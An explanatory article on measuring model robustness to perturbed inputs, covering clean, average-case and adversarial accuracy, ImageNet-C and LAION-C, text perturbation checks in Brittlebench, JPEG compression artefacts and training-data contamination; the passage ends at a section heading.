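# Testing a model on perturbed inputs when it was trained on clean data

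## What is being tested: clean training, perturbed inputs and two kinds of accuracy

A perturbation test measures how often a machine-learning model still gives the right answer after its inputs have been altered. The tester takes inputs with known answers, alters them, for example by adding noise to photos or misspelling some words, then runs the model again and counts the correct answers. Developers mostly train models on fairly clean data, but the images, audio and text that models receive in use are less clean, so accuracy on the original test data can be a poor guide to how well a model will work in practice. The result also depends heavily on how the tester chooses the alterations. Choosing them at random gives an average accuracy, while searching for the most harmful alteration of each input gives a worst-case accuracy, which may be much lower.

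ResNet-50 is a neural network that sorts photos into 1,000 categories. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million labelled photos from the ImageNet collection. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports that the network's first answer is wrong for 23.9% of ordinary ImageNet photos held back from training, so its accuracy is 76.1%. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) ran the same network on the same photos after software had added noise, blur, fog and other damage, and its accuracy fell to 39.2%. A person could still name the object in most of the damaged photos.

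### Two distributions and a set of errors

The clean distribution, p, is the distribution of unperturbed inputs and labels from which the training data came. For ResNet-50, p is roughly the distribution of photos like those that ImageNet's makers collected, with the labels they gave them. "Clean" means only that the tester has not altered the photos, some of which are already blurry or grainy.

The perturbation distribution specifies which changes the tester makes to an input and how often. To get one draw from the perturbed distribution, q, the tester draws a photo from p, draws a change from the perturbation distribution, and applies the change to the photo. The mismatch is any difference between q and the distribution the model was trained on.

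Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the frequencies in the rule to approximate those of the real world, but someone has to choose them, and the score depends on the choice. The 39.2% comes from ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photos that gives equal weight to fifteen kinds of damage at five levels of severity, although most cameras record changes in daylight more often than views through frosted glass. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, list separate scores for InceptionV3, another ImageNet classifier: 68.6% under changed brightness, 40.3% under Gaussian noise (random, independent changes to every pixel) and 26.4% under glass blur. A tester who mixed nine parts brightness with one part glass blur would report about 64% for this network, while one who reversed the proportions would report about 31%.

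All of this assumes that the perturbations are label-preserving, meaning that the altered input has the same right answer as the original. Ford and colleagues assume this throughout. Testers rely on the assumption because they seldom collect new labels, and instead score the noisy photo against the label of the clean one. But severe damage can make the assumption false. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. If a dog in a photo is no longer recognisable, a tester who still requires the answer "dog" marks the network wrong for an error that any person would make. In text, a much smaller change can alter the right answer, since one wrong letter turns "now" into "not".

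Covariate shift is statisticians' term for a change in the inputs that does not change the answers. Schneider and colleagues define it by splitting the probability of an input x with label y into p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) is how common the input is and p(y|x) is how likely the label is for that input. Under covariate shift, the first factor differs between the training distribution p and the test distribution q, so q(x) ≠ p(x), but the second stays the same, so q(y|x) = p(y|x). Noisy photos of dogs, for example, are rare in ImageNet and common in the test, but "dog" is the right label in both. Because the task has not changed, the tester can look for the cause of a fall in accuracy from 76.1% to 39.2% in the network or in detail that the damage destroyed. The second equation is hard to check, because hardly any photo in p has heavy artificial fog, so p barely determines what the label of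 such a photo should be and people have to judge it.

The last term to define is the error set E, which contains every input the model gets wrong. E is specific to one model, and retraining changes it. It extends far beyond any test set because it contains photos nobody has taken, including every misclassified noisy version of every photo.

### Clean, average-case and adversarial accuracy

With p, q and E in hand, three short formulas cover most of what testers report. They follow the notation of Ford and colleagues, where P stands for probability:

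Clean accuracy = P(x ∉ E), with x drawn from p

Average-case accuracy = P(x ∉ E), with x drawn from q

Adversarial accuracy = P(d(x, E) > ε), with x drawn from p

Clean accuracy and accuracy on perturbed inputs differ only in where the inputs come from. ResNet-50 has 76.1% accuracy on clean inputs and 39.2% on perturbed ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the second as the average, over perturbations c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y, where f is the model and y is the label of the clean input x. The two definitions are equivalent as long as the perturbations preserve labels.

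Adversarial accuracy again starts from clean inputs. Here d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error, and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on how far an input may be moved. A photo counts as a success only if the model gets every version of it within the budget right, so a single error makes it a failure, however unlikely that error would be to turn up by chance. Adversarial accuracy therefore depends on how close the error set comes to clean photos, while average-case accuracy depends on how much of q the error set covers.

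A common budget for ImageNet is 4/255, which lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Most people would not notice the change. An attack is a procedure that searches for a harmful perturbation for a given model and input. ResNet-50's developers did nothing to defend it against attacks within that budget, but others have trained classifiers to resist them. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of defended and undefended classifiers, reports that the defended ImageNet models reach 50–84% accuracy on clean photos and 26–64% under attack. Its undefended reference model reaches 93.58% on clean photos.

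Adversarial accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an input that the model already gets wrong is at distance zero from E. It can exceed average-case accuracy, though, unless every change that the tester might draw at random also fits within the budget. Fog exceeds the budget because it shifts most pixels by far more than 4 steps, so the definitions allow a model to score higher under attack than in fog.

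The three numbers also differ in how far a tester can trust them. Testers measure clean and average-case accuracy by counting correct answers, and more test photos make these figures more precise. For adversarial accuracy, Ford and colleagues point out that an exact answer requires solving an NP-hard problem (one of a class with no known fast method) for every test input. Testers instead run an attack, which can miss errors, so the reported accuracy is an upper limit. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports scores for defended ImageNet classifiers under two attacks at the 4/255 budget. One classifier had 48.4% accuracy against PGD100, which changes the image in 100 small steps towards higher error, and 42.4% against AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks.

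Hendrycks and Dietterich give a different formula for the adversarial case:

minimum over all δ with ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y), with (x, y) drawn from p

Here δ is the change and b the budget. The minimum stands outside the probability, so on a literal reading the formula selects a single δ and adds it to every photo. In Ford and colleagues' version, each photo has its own nearest error and so its own δ. Suppose a test has two photos and the budget allows two changes, one that makes the model misclassify only the first photo and one that does so only for the second. Applying either change to both photos leaves accuracy at 50%, while choosing a separate change for each photo lowers it to 0%. In general, per-input accuracy is never higher than accuracy under a shared change, so anyone comparing published numbers should know which kind they have. Hendrycks and Dietterich may have meant their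 formula as shorthand, since they describe an adversarial image as a clean image with a carefully crafted distortion. The per-input form is now the usual one. For instance, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, take the worst loss for each input and then average over inputs.

### Whether the answer changes at all

Some tests compare the model's answer on a perturbed input with its answer on the original input, rather than with the correct answer. Prediction stability is the probability that these two answers match, or f(c(x)) = f(x). It needs no labels, so it is easy to measure on inputs from a system already in use.

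Stability differs from accuracy. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly stable, whatever its accuracy. A perturbation can also lower stability without lowering accuracy, by turning a wrong answer into a right one or into another wrong one. But accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of changed answers, because every photo that goes from right to wrong is one on which the answer changed. ResNet-50's accuracy was 36.9 points lower on ImageNet-C than on the clean photos, so its answer must have changed on at least 36.9% of the damaged photos, and probably on more.

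Hendrycks and Dietterich measured stability on short sequences in which a photo gradually tilts, brightens or changes size. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a 15.6% chance of switching its answer from one frame to the next as the size changed. They also found that batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network, made the image classifier VGG-19 more accurate on damaged photos but less stable on the sequences. The two tests used different kinds of damage, so some of that contrast may come from the images rather than from the difference between accuracy and stability.

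Papers on robustness often don't state which comparison they make. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with the model's answer to the altered input: its answer to the original input, the correct answer to the original, or the correct answer to the altered input. All three agree if the model was right about the original and the perturbation preserves the label, but otherwise they can differ widely. The third comparison is ideal, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that testers usually have no labels for altered inputs, and it uses the original's label instead, as ImageNet-C does. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines probabilistic robustness as the share of random perturbations of one input that leave the model's prediction unchanged. Other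 work uses the same term for the share that leave the prediction correct.

### How the two kinds of test came apart

Speech researchers were testing recognisers in noise long before image classifiers worked well enough for their robustness to be a concern. Aurora 2, a standard task from around 2000, consists of spoken digits mixed with recorded noise from places such as streets and restaurants. In *Environmental Robustness*, a 2008 handbook chapter, Droppo and Acero report that a recogniser trained on clean speech got 99.62% of words right without noise, 94.58% with mild noise and 15.40% when the noise was as strong as the voice. They attribute the drop to "acoustic mismatch" between training and test data. A recogniser trained on noisy speech scored 66.42% at the same noise level, so mismatch accounts for much of the loss, although noise that loud would hurt any recogniser. According to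 Hendrycks and Dietterich, speech researchers cared less about worst-case audio because everyday noise was always present and nobody had solved it.

Image research took a different direction after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a search could find tiny changes to an image that made a network misclassify it. On handwritten digits, a network was still 51% accurate under random noise so heavy that the digits were hard to read, but far smaller changes found by search reduced its accuracy to 0%. Research then focused mostly on attacks and defences, to the point where, as Hendrycks and Dietterich complain, many papers used "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness.

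Some image research continued to study random noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that linear classifiers tolerate much larger random changes than adversarial ones. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers and to noise that is partly random and partly chosen. Several groups had also tested networks on blurred or noisy photos. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added a side-by-side presentation of the average-case and adversarial formulas as separate measures, and a shared benchmark for the average case.

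Benchmarks still report the two kinds of accuracy separately. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, scores models on damaged photos by plain average accuracy over damage types and severities, and measures adversarial accuracy with AutoAttack. *PRBench* (2025) covers 229 trained models and reports accuracy, probabilistic robustness and adversarial robustness separately. Ford and colleagues think the two research communities are working on essentially the same problem, since both measures depend on the same error set. Both do depend on E, but a model's score on one test is still little help in predicting its score on the other, because random draws and a search probe different parts of E.

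### What the tester has to decide, in order

1. Which model, and which clean distribution? Clean accuracy comes first, on inputs that the developers did not train on. Without the 76.1%, nobody could tell whether 39.2% was a collapse or just a weak network.
2. Which perturbations, how often and how severe? The place of use should settle this. A classifier for a car park needs rain and darkness more than it needs frosted glass. People should then look at a sample of the altered inputs and confirm that the right answers survived.
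3. Did the training data already contain such inputs? A network trained on millions of grainy phone pictures is on familiar ground with grainy pictures, and a test with added grain then measures something other than mismatch.
4. How large is the mismatch, and is it worth training a second model on perturbed data to find out how much of the loss comes from it? The noise-trained recogniser on Aurora 2 did that job for speech.
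5. Accuracy, stability or both? The weights for the average belong to this decision, and the tester should fix them before seeing any scores.
6. Could anyone gain from making the model fail? Zhao ties adversarial robustness to security and the probabilistic kind to safety, and considers worst-case tests often unnecessary where nobody is attacking. If somebody might be, the tester has to set a budget and run an attack, whatever the average was.
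7. What score is good enough? Zhao's standard for safety is a failure risk below an acceptable threshold, which need not be zero. Where the threshold lies depends on what a wrong answer costs, and the people who would bear that cost should have a say in it before the test runs.

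## Choosing the perturbations and checking that the right answer survives

A tester can choose perturbations that imitate the conditions in which people will use the model, and make each one as common in the test as it is likely to be in practice. The results then estimate how often the model will fail in that particular use. Alternatively, the tester can run a stress test, which applies a varied list of perturbations and weights them equally. A stress test shows where a model is weak and how it compares with other models, but it does not estimate the failure rate for any real use.

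### Imitating the conditions of use

Software engineers call the frequencies of different inputs in use the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the idea to neural networks that classify inputs. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell and how often the model errs there, and add up the products:

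λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the model gets the next input wrong, Opᵢ is the probability that the input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell.

The same sum works for perturbations if each cell stands for a condition of use. Suppose a car-park camera takes 70% of its pictures in clear daylight, 20% in rain and 10% in darkness, and a classifier's error rates in those conditions are 2%, 10% and 30%. Then λ = 0.014 + 0.020 + 0.030 = 0.064, or 6.4%. A stress test that weighted the three conditions equally would give an error rate of 14%. The car park's owner needs the 6.4% figure, but it holds only for that car park and only if the weights are right.

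The weights are often hard to get. Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy testing already assumes that the test set is a random sample of future use. This assumption may fail because people normally balance training data so that the model learns even rare categories. Showing high reliability also takes a lot of data. Testing 3,000 independent inputs without an error shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

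*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) warns that testers who ignore the profile when searching for failures may waste effort on inputs that users rarely meet. A tester who doesn't yet know the profile can keep a separate score for each perturbation and weight the scores once the profile is known.

### ImageNet-C as a stress test

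ImageNet-C is the standard example of a varied list. Hendrycks and Dietterich drew its fifteen types of damage from four groups:

| Group | Types | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, glass in front of the object, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
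| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Lighting, local stretching, enlarging a small image, file compression |

Software makes 75 damaged versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, one for each combination of damage type and severity. Where possible, it also varies the damage within a type and severity. For instance, it generates a new fog pattern for each photo, so a network can't do well by handling only one pattern.

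The list only tests how a model handles unfamiliar damage if developers don't train on it. Developers who tuned a model on the main fifteen types would overestimate how well it copes with damage in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the list, though they allow training with other distortions. They also supply four extra types for checking progress during development, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

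In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested how well a score on such a list predicts performance in real bad weather. They used models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photos. They tested the models on Cityscapes photos with the fifteen types of artificial damage, and on ACDC, a collection of similar scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

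Across models, the average score under artificial damage had a linear correlation of 0.759 with the score on the real photos. The correlations for individual conditions varied much more: 0.867 for artificial and real snow, 0.349 for artificial and real fog, and 0.270 for changed brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. The snow correlation was high even though artificial snow looks different from real snow to a person, so visual similarity was not a reliable guide either.

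Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial damage is a reliable substitute for real bad weather, so researchers needn't photograph the real thing. That goes too far for anyone testing a model for a particular place. A correlation across models helps to pick the better model, but it doesn't give that model's accuracy in fog, and some of the correlation may be because good models do better on everything. A tester who cares about fog or darkness should collect at least a small set of real photos of those conditions.

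### Setting the severity

Severity numbers are labels, and the same number can mean very different amounts of damage. Ford and colleagues list the accuracy of InceptionV3, trained on clean photos, at each of ImageNet-C's five settings for contrast and fog:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 68.2% | 63.4% | 53.9% | 30.7% | 9.7% |
| Fog | 67.3% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 58.1% | 51.0% |

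Between severities 3 and 4, the network lost 23 points under changed contrast and only 1.4 under fog. The right range also depends on the task. Agnihotri and colleagues used only severity 3 for their street scenes because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for labelling pixels.

One remedy is to measure severity by how much a person can still see. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, use a formula called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered image. They define the visual change as

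Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF)

so that 0 means no visible loss and 1 means that nothing is left to see. This works better than the software's own settings because one setting can have opposite effects on different photos. Brightening makes objects in a dark photo easier to see and objects in a bright photo harder to see.

To test a model, they drew settings at random, computed Δ for every altered image, and plotted accuracy against Δ. The model's score is the area under a smooth curve through the points, which is its average accuracy as Δ goes from 0 to 1. They drew similar curves for people, using an online experiment in which 7,718 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories. This gave about 70,000 answers for damaged images and 50,000 for undamaged ones. Human accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly once Δ passed a turning point, about 0.8 for one type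 of noise.

On this scale ImageNet-C has large gaps. Shen and colleagues divided the range of Δ into 40 equal steps and counted a step as covered if at least 20 images fell in it. ImageNet-C covered 33% of the range for motion blur and for glass blur, and 59% for brightness, the highest of the nine types they checked. For Gaussian noise it had almost no images with Δ below 0.5, so it hardly tested mild noise. This affected the ranking of models. Of two ResNet-50 networks with different training, the one that did better on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise did worse over the full range.

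A tester can use the human curve to decide where to stop. Up to the turning point, most people can still recognize what is in the image, so the model's errors there are mostly ones that a person would avoid. Beyond it, a wrong answer is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model. But a person's failure doesn't prove that the image no longer contains enough information to recognize it. The participants had very little time, and under Gaussian noise the three best networks beat them when Δ was above 0.85. The scale also relies on VIF, which handles changes to pixel values but not rotations or other changes of shape.

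The group also found that people did about equally well under four kinds of noise, including Gaussian and impulse noise, and under five kinds of blur. A tester can therefore calibrate severity on one kind of noise and reuse the human results for the other three. The models still have to be tested on each kind separately, because most performed better on one kind of noise than on another that looked the same to people.

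### Does the right answer survive?

A limit on the size of a change doesn't guarantee that the right answer stays the same. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) show this in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* with a photo of a rose hip, the fruit of the rose. They alter the photo in four ways, and each time the largest change to any colour value is 240 steps out of 255. After noise, motion blur or a change of saturation, the photo still shows a rose hip. The fourth change turns it into a picture of something else, so a classifier that still answered "rose hip" would be wrong.

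Lost and changed answers distort scores in different ways. If the damage destroys the answer, the model can only guess. Let d be the share of inputs whose answer is lost, a the accuracy on the rest, and g the success rate of guessing. The measured accuracy is then

(1 − d) · a + d · g

For a four-option quiz with d = 10%, a = 80% and g = 25%, this comes to 74.5%. The tester would report a fall of 5.5 points even if the perturbation had not reduced the model's accuracy on the questions that still had an answer. If the perturbation instead changes the right answer, scoring against the old label marks the new right answer as wrong and the old one as correct.

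Text is harder to check than images, because a reader can easily miss one lost word. Brittlebench, a test suite from Meta, includes one of the more careful checks. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, take existing benchmarks for language models and alter the questions in four groups of ways:

- Word changes: typos, missing stopwords (short common words such as "of"), words split or run together, and extra spaces. By default each word has a 50% chance of a typo and a 30% chance of a split or merger.
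- Augmentation: an added persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the question.
- Paraphrase: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewording, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Putting typos in half the words is a stress test, since most people leave far fewer in a question. Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They also prevent the typo generator from changing equations.

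They then checked the four changes most likely to break a question: typos, missing stopwords, split words and merged words. For each change on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, GPT-5 judged whether 100 altered questions had kept their crucial information, and three expert annotators judged 35. When crucial information was lost, the judges recorded whether the damage was to a logical word, a mathematical expression or a scientific term. GPT-5 found 5 failures in 2,400 cases, so by its count 99.8% of the questions kept the crucial information. The failures came from changes to small words and symbols that the logic of the question depended on. For example, splitting "greater than" can change the structure of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities unclear.

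The 99.8% is GPT-5's figure, and the annotators may have been stricter. They agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases, but GPT-5 reported a failure in only 0.2% of its cases. Unless it reported far more failures in the shared sample, most of the 6% in dispute must be cases where people found a lost answer that GPT-5 did not report. A model that can guess a missing word may fail to flag that it is missing. The difference matters since the effects under study are small. Typos lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, by 4.3 points. A tester who uses a model as judge should therefore also publish the failure rate that people found.

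Romanou and colleagues also compared each altered question with its original by turning both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The average similarity was 0.962 out of 1. This is weak evidence that the right answer survived, since a long question that has lost only the word "not" may still score high.

Three annotators rated the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers had mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases to make sure the annotators used the whole scale. Paraphrases that preserve the right answer can still distort a test by changing its difficulty. The researchers suggest that rewording by a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language.

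A check on one task may not apply to another. On HumanEval, where a model writes short programs, Romanou and colleagues found that models copied split words from the question into their code. One model wrote "numbe r" for "number", and the program failed although its logic was right. An evaluator who would let a human programmer correct such a name has to decide whether to count the error as a failure to program or a side effect of the test.

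### The JPEG files of ImageNet-C

A test input can contain a perturbation that nobody chose in addition to a well-chosen one. Testers can download the damaged photos in ImageNet-C or run the code that damages them. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the downloadable photos as lightly compressed JPEG files, and JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. They state that a photo with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight JPEG damage.

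Ford and colleagues trained an InceptionV3 network on photos with added Gaussian noise, then tested it on Gaussian noise at the highest severity. The network got 57% right when they ran the code themselves and passed the photos straight to it from the computer's memory, but 10% right on the released files, which had been compressed. In one example it recognised a space shuttle with 99% confidence, then called the compressed version a submarine with 52% confidence, though a person can hardly see the difference between the two pictures.

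The same network averaged 63.6% over the five severities on photos with JPEG damage and no added noise, so compression alone doesn't explain the fall. It could handle heavy noise and compression separately, but not light compression on top of heavy noise. This is probably because it had learned to expect noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, and compression changes that pattern.

The files also changed the comparison between this network and one trained only on clean photos:

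| Test | Training | In memory | Released files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, average of five severities | Clean | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Gaussian noise, average of five severities | With noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Fog, lowest severity | Clean | 67.3% | 61.3% |
| Fog, lowest severity | With noise | 65.1% | 62.9% |

Under Gaussian noise, the advantage of training with noise shrank from 27.2 points to 3.7. In light fog, the clean-trained network was ahead on images held in memory but behind on images read from files, so the choice between the two networks could have depended on the file format.

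The simplest precaution is to save altered inputs without loss. CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with much smaller images, stores the exact pixel values, and Ford and colleagues note that saving them added no noise. Testers should also look at the exact input the model receives, after all saving, loading and resizing.

It also helps to run clean inputs through the same steps, which catches mistakes such as a bad crop. That might have missed the JPEG problem, though, because the worst damage came from noise and compression combined. A better check is to score a few hundred inputs altered in memory, then save them, reload them and score them again, at every severity. The two scores should match. Anyone publishing a result should also state whether they scored the inputs in memory or from saved files, because a score measured in memory will usually look too good beside older scores from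 the files.

Compressed files are sometimes the right choice. Many cameras save photos as JPEGs, so compression often follows sensor noise. For a classifier that will receive such photos, the 10% may be a better forecast than the 57%, but a tester who wants to measure the effect of noise alone needs the 57%. Text can also be changed before it reaches the model. If a chat program strips spaces from the ends of every message, a test that sends padded questions directly to the model measures the effect of a perturbation that users of that program can't produce.

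## Checking whether the training data already contained the perturbation

Noise and blur are unfamiliar to a model only if its training data contained little of them. It was fair to assume this of ResNet-50, because its training photos came from ImageNet, where people had checked the pictures. Many newer image models are trained on images that software collects from the web with little filtering. LAION-400M, a well-known public collection, has about 400 million captioned images, some of them grainy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. Web text is noisy too, and includes misspelled words in online forums. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) uses a reference model to split FineWeb, a large collection of web text, into clean and noisy parts.

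So "trained on clean data" is often untrue today. A model may score well on noisy photos because it learned from noisy photos, not because it generalises to damage that was absent from its training data. The difference matters to anyone who uses the score to predict how the model will handle other damage, but hardly matters to someone who needs a model for noisy photos and has tested it on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data.

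### How much exposure can explain

The best direct evidence comes from CLIP models, which learn to match web images with their captions and can then classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. They recognise sketches and paintings of objects far better than ImageNet classifiers. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) took a training set of 201 million images and removed 8.3 million that were each closer to some test sketch than any ImageNet training photo was. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8% after retraining. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photos would have scored about 14%, so they concluded that very similar images explain little of CLIP's success.

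A year later, much the same group came to a different view. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that after such a removal at least 6.4% of the training images were still sketches, paintings or other renditions. They therefore trained a classifier to tell photos from renditions, kept only the images that it confidently called photos, and trained CLIP on those:

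| Training images (57 million each time) | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photos and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photos with renditions more than doubled the score on renditions and lowered the score on photos by less than a point. The low score in the top row must therefore come mainly from the missing renditions, not from a side effect of the filter.

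The group distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contain copies of the test images, from domain contamination, where they contain other images of the same style. In a perturbation test, domain contamination would mean that the training data contain different photos with the same type of damage. Removing duplicates of the test set, a common precaution, leaves those photos in place. The CLIP experiment concerned style, though, and exposure during training may help more or less with blur and noise.

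### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests generalisation in web-trained models, and offer a replacement with damage so artificial that it should be rare even on the web. Its six distortions are:

- Mosaic: the software divides the photo into tiles and replaces each with a small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched: it shifts strips of the photo sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
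- Vertical lines: it redraws the photo as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric shapes: it covers the photo with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- Stickers: it pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photos on top.
- Luminance checkerboard: it brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.

Each of the six distortions has five levels of severity. Li and colleagues applied all thirty combinations to 4,368 ImageNet photos, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair, producing 131,040 test images. They tested 58 vision models on these images, and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample of 48,000. They also collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory, who each saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds apiece and had 2 seconds to pick a class.

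| | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| Best vision model (EVA-G) | 67.5% |
| Best human observers | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average human observer | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

The best human score is the top score on each distortion, since each person saw only two of the six. The best person was ahead of the best model on mosaics (58.0% against 53.6%) and level with it on glitched photos (78.7% against 78.2%). The best model was slightly ahead on vertical lines, although people beat every model at the highest severity. It was far ahead on the luminance checkerboard (98.6% against 63.4%) and clearly ahead on shapes and stickers. The shapes and stickers hide most of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use what remains of the background.

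Models can match people on these strange images, which suggests that they have learned something more general than how to read noisy and blurred photos. But LAION-C may be less new to some models than to others. The two highest-scoring models were trained partly by masked image modelling, in which the network fills in hidden patches of an image. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps with hidden objects. If so, the images with shapes and stickers are unlike most web images but quite like these two models' training images.

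### Three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar

To show that ImageNet-C is close to web data, Li and colleagues first searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruption types and related words. They easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. This shows that LAION contains such images, but not how many.

On ImageNet-C, modern models score similarly and lose little accuracy as the corruptions become more severe, while on LAION-C their scores differ widely. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so the benchmarks order roughly one pair of models in six differently. LAION-C is therefore more useful for telling good models apart, whether or not its corruptions are rarer in their training data.

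Their last comparison uses a distance between collections of images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses a neural network to turn every image into a list of numbers, called features, and then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the features in the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is 0 when the means and covariances are the same, and it grows as they move apart. With features from a CLIP-trained network, the FID between LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40, and the FID between LAION and LAION-C was about 70.

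The difference is in the direction Li and colleagues expected, but the 40 is hard to interpret by itself. Some of it probably comes from ImageNet's subject matter, such as its many breeds of dog, so a tester should also compute the distance from the training data to the undamaged test photos. The result also depends on the network used to extract the features. If the network has learned to ignore blur, it will give sharp and blurred photos similar features, so blurring the test photos will barely change the FID even if the training data contained no blur.

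### Hard is not the same as new

The comparison of scores assumes that if web-trained models do much worse on one test than on another, the harder test is probably further from their training data. This assumption is the weakest part of the case. Li and colleagues set the highest severity of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision model could only guess, which makes the test hard whatever LAION contains. Some of the difficulty also comes from missing information, because stickers cover an average of 66% of the object at the lowest severity and 92% at the highest.

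Models can do well on new perturbations, as the 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard shows, and badly on familiar ones. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested image-text models on 49 kinds of alteration. Some of the largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling, a category that includes enlarging an image. Enlarged images are common online, so lack of exposure probably doesn't explain these losses. Wrong labels can also make a test look hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photos on which 22 image-text models scored an average of 3.7 points below what their ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted. With corrected labels, they scored 2.1 points above that prediction.

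Retraining gives better evidence. Li and colleagues trained one large network further on ImageNet photos with the LAION-C distortions, and its accuracy on the most severe vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The information needed for the right answer was still in those images, but the network had not learned to use it, as one would expect if the distortion was new. On the most severe mosaics it rose from 14.7% to only 47.7%, so lost information may explain much of the difficulty there. (For shapes and stickers the paper's figures conflict.)

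Another way to separate the two is to make the familiar and the new test equally hard. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty by how far people's accuracy on distorted images falls below their accuracy on undistorted ones, in units of the spread between undistorted results. People did no better than chance in 11 of the 65 conditions, and a tester should probably leave such conditions out. Xu and colleagues call their scale a degree of being "out-of-distribution", the usual term for inputs unlike the training data, but it measures difficulty for people and does not depend on any model's training set.

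### When training alterations resemble the test

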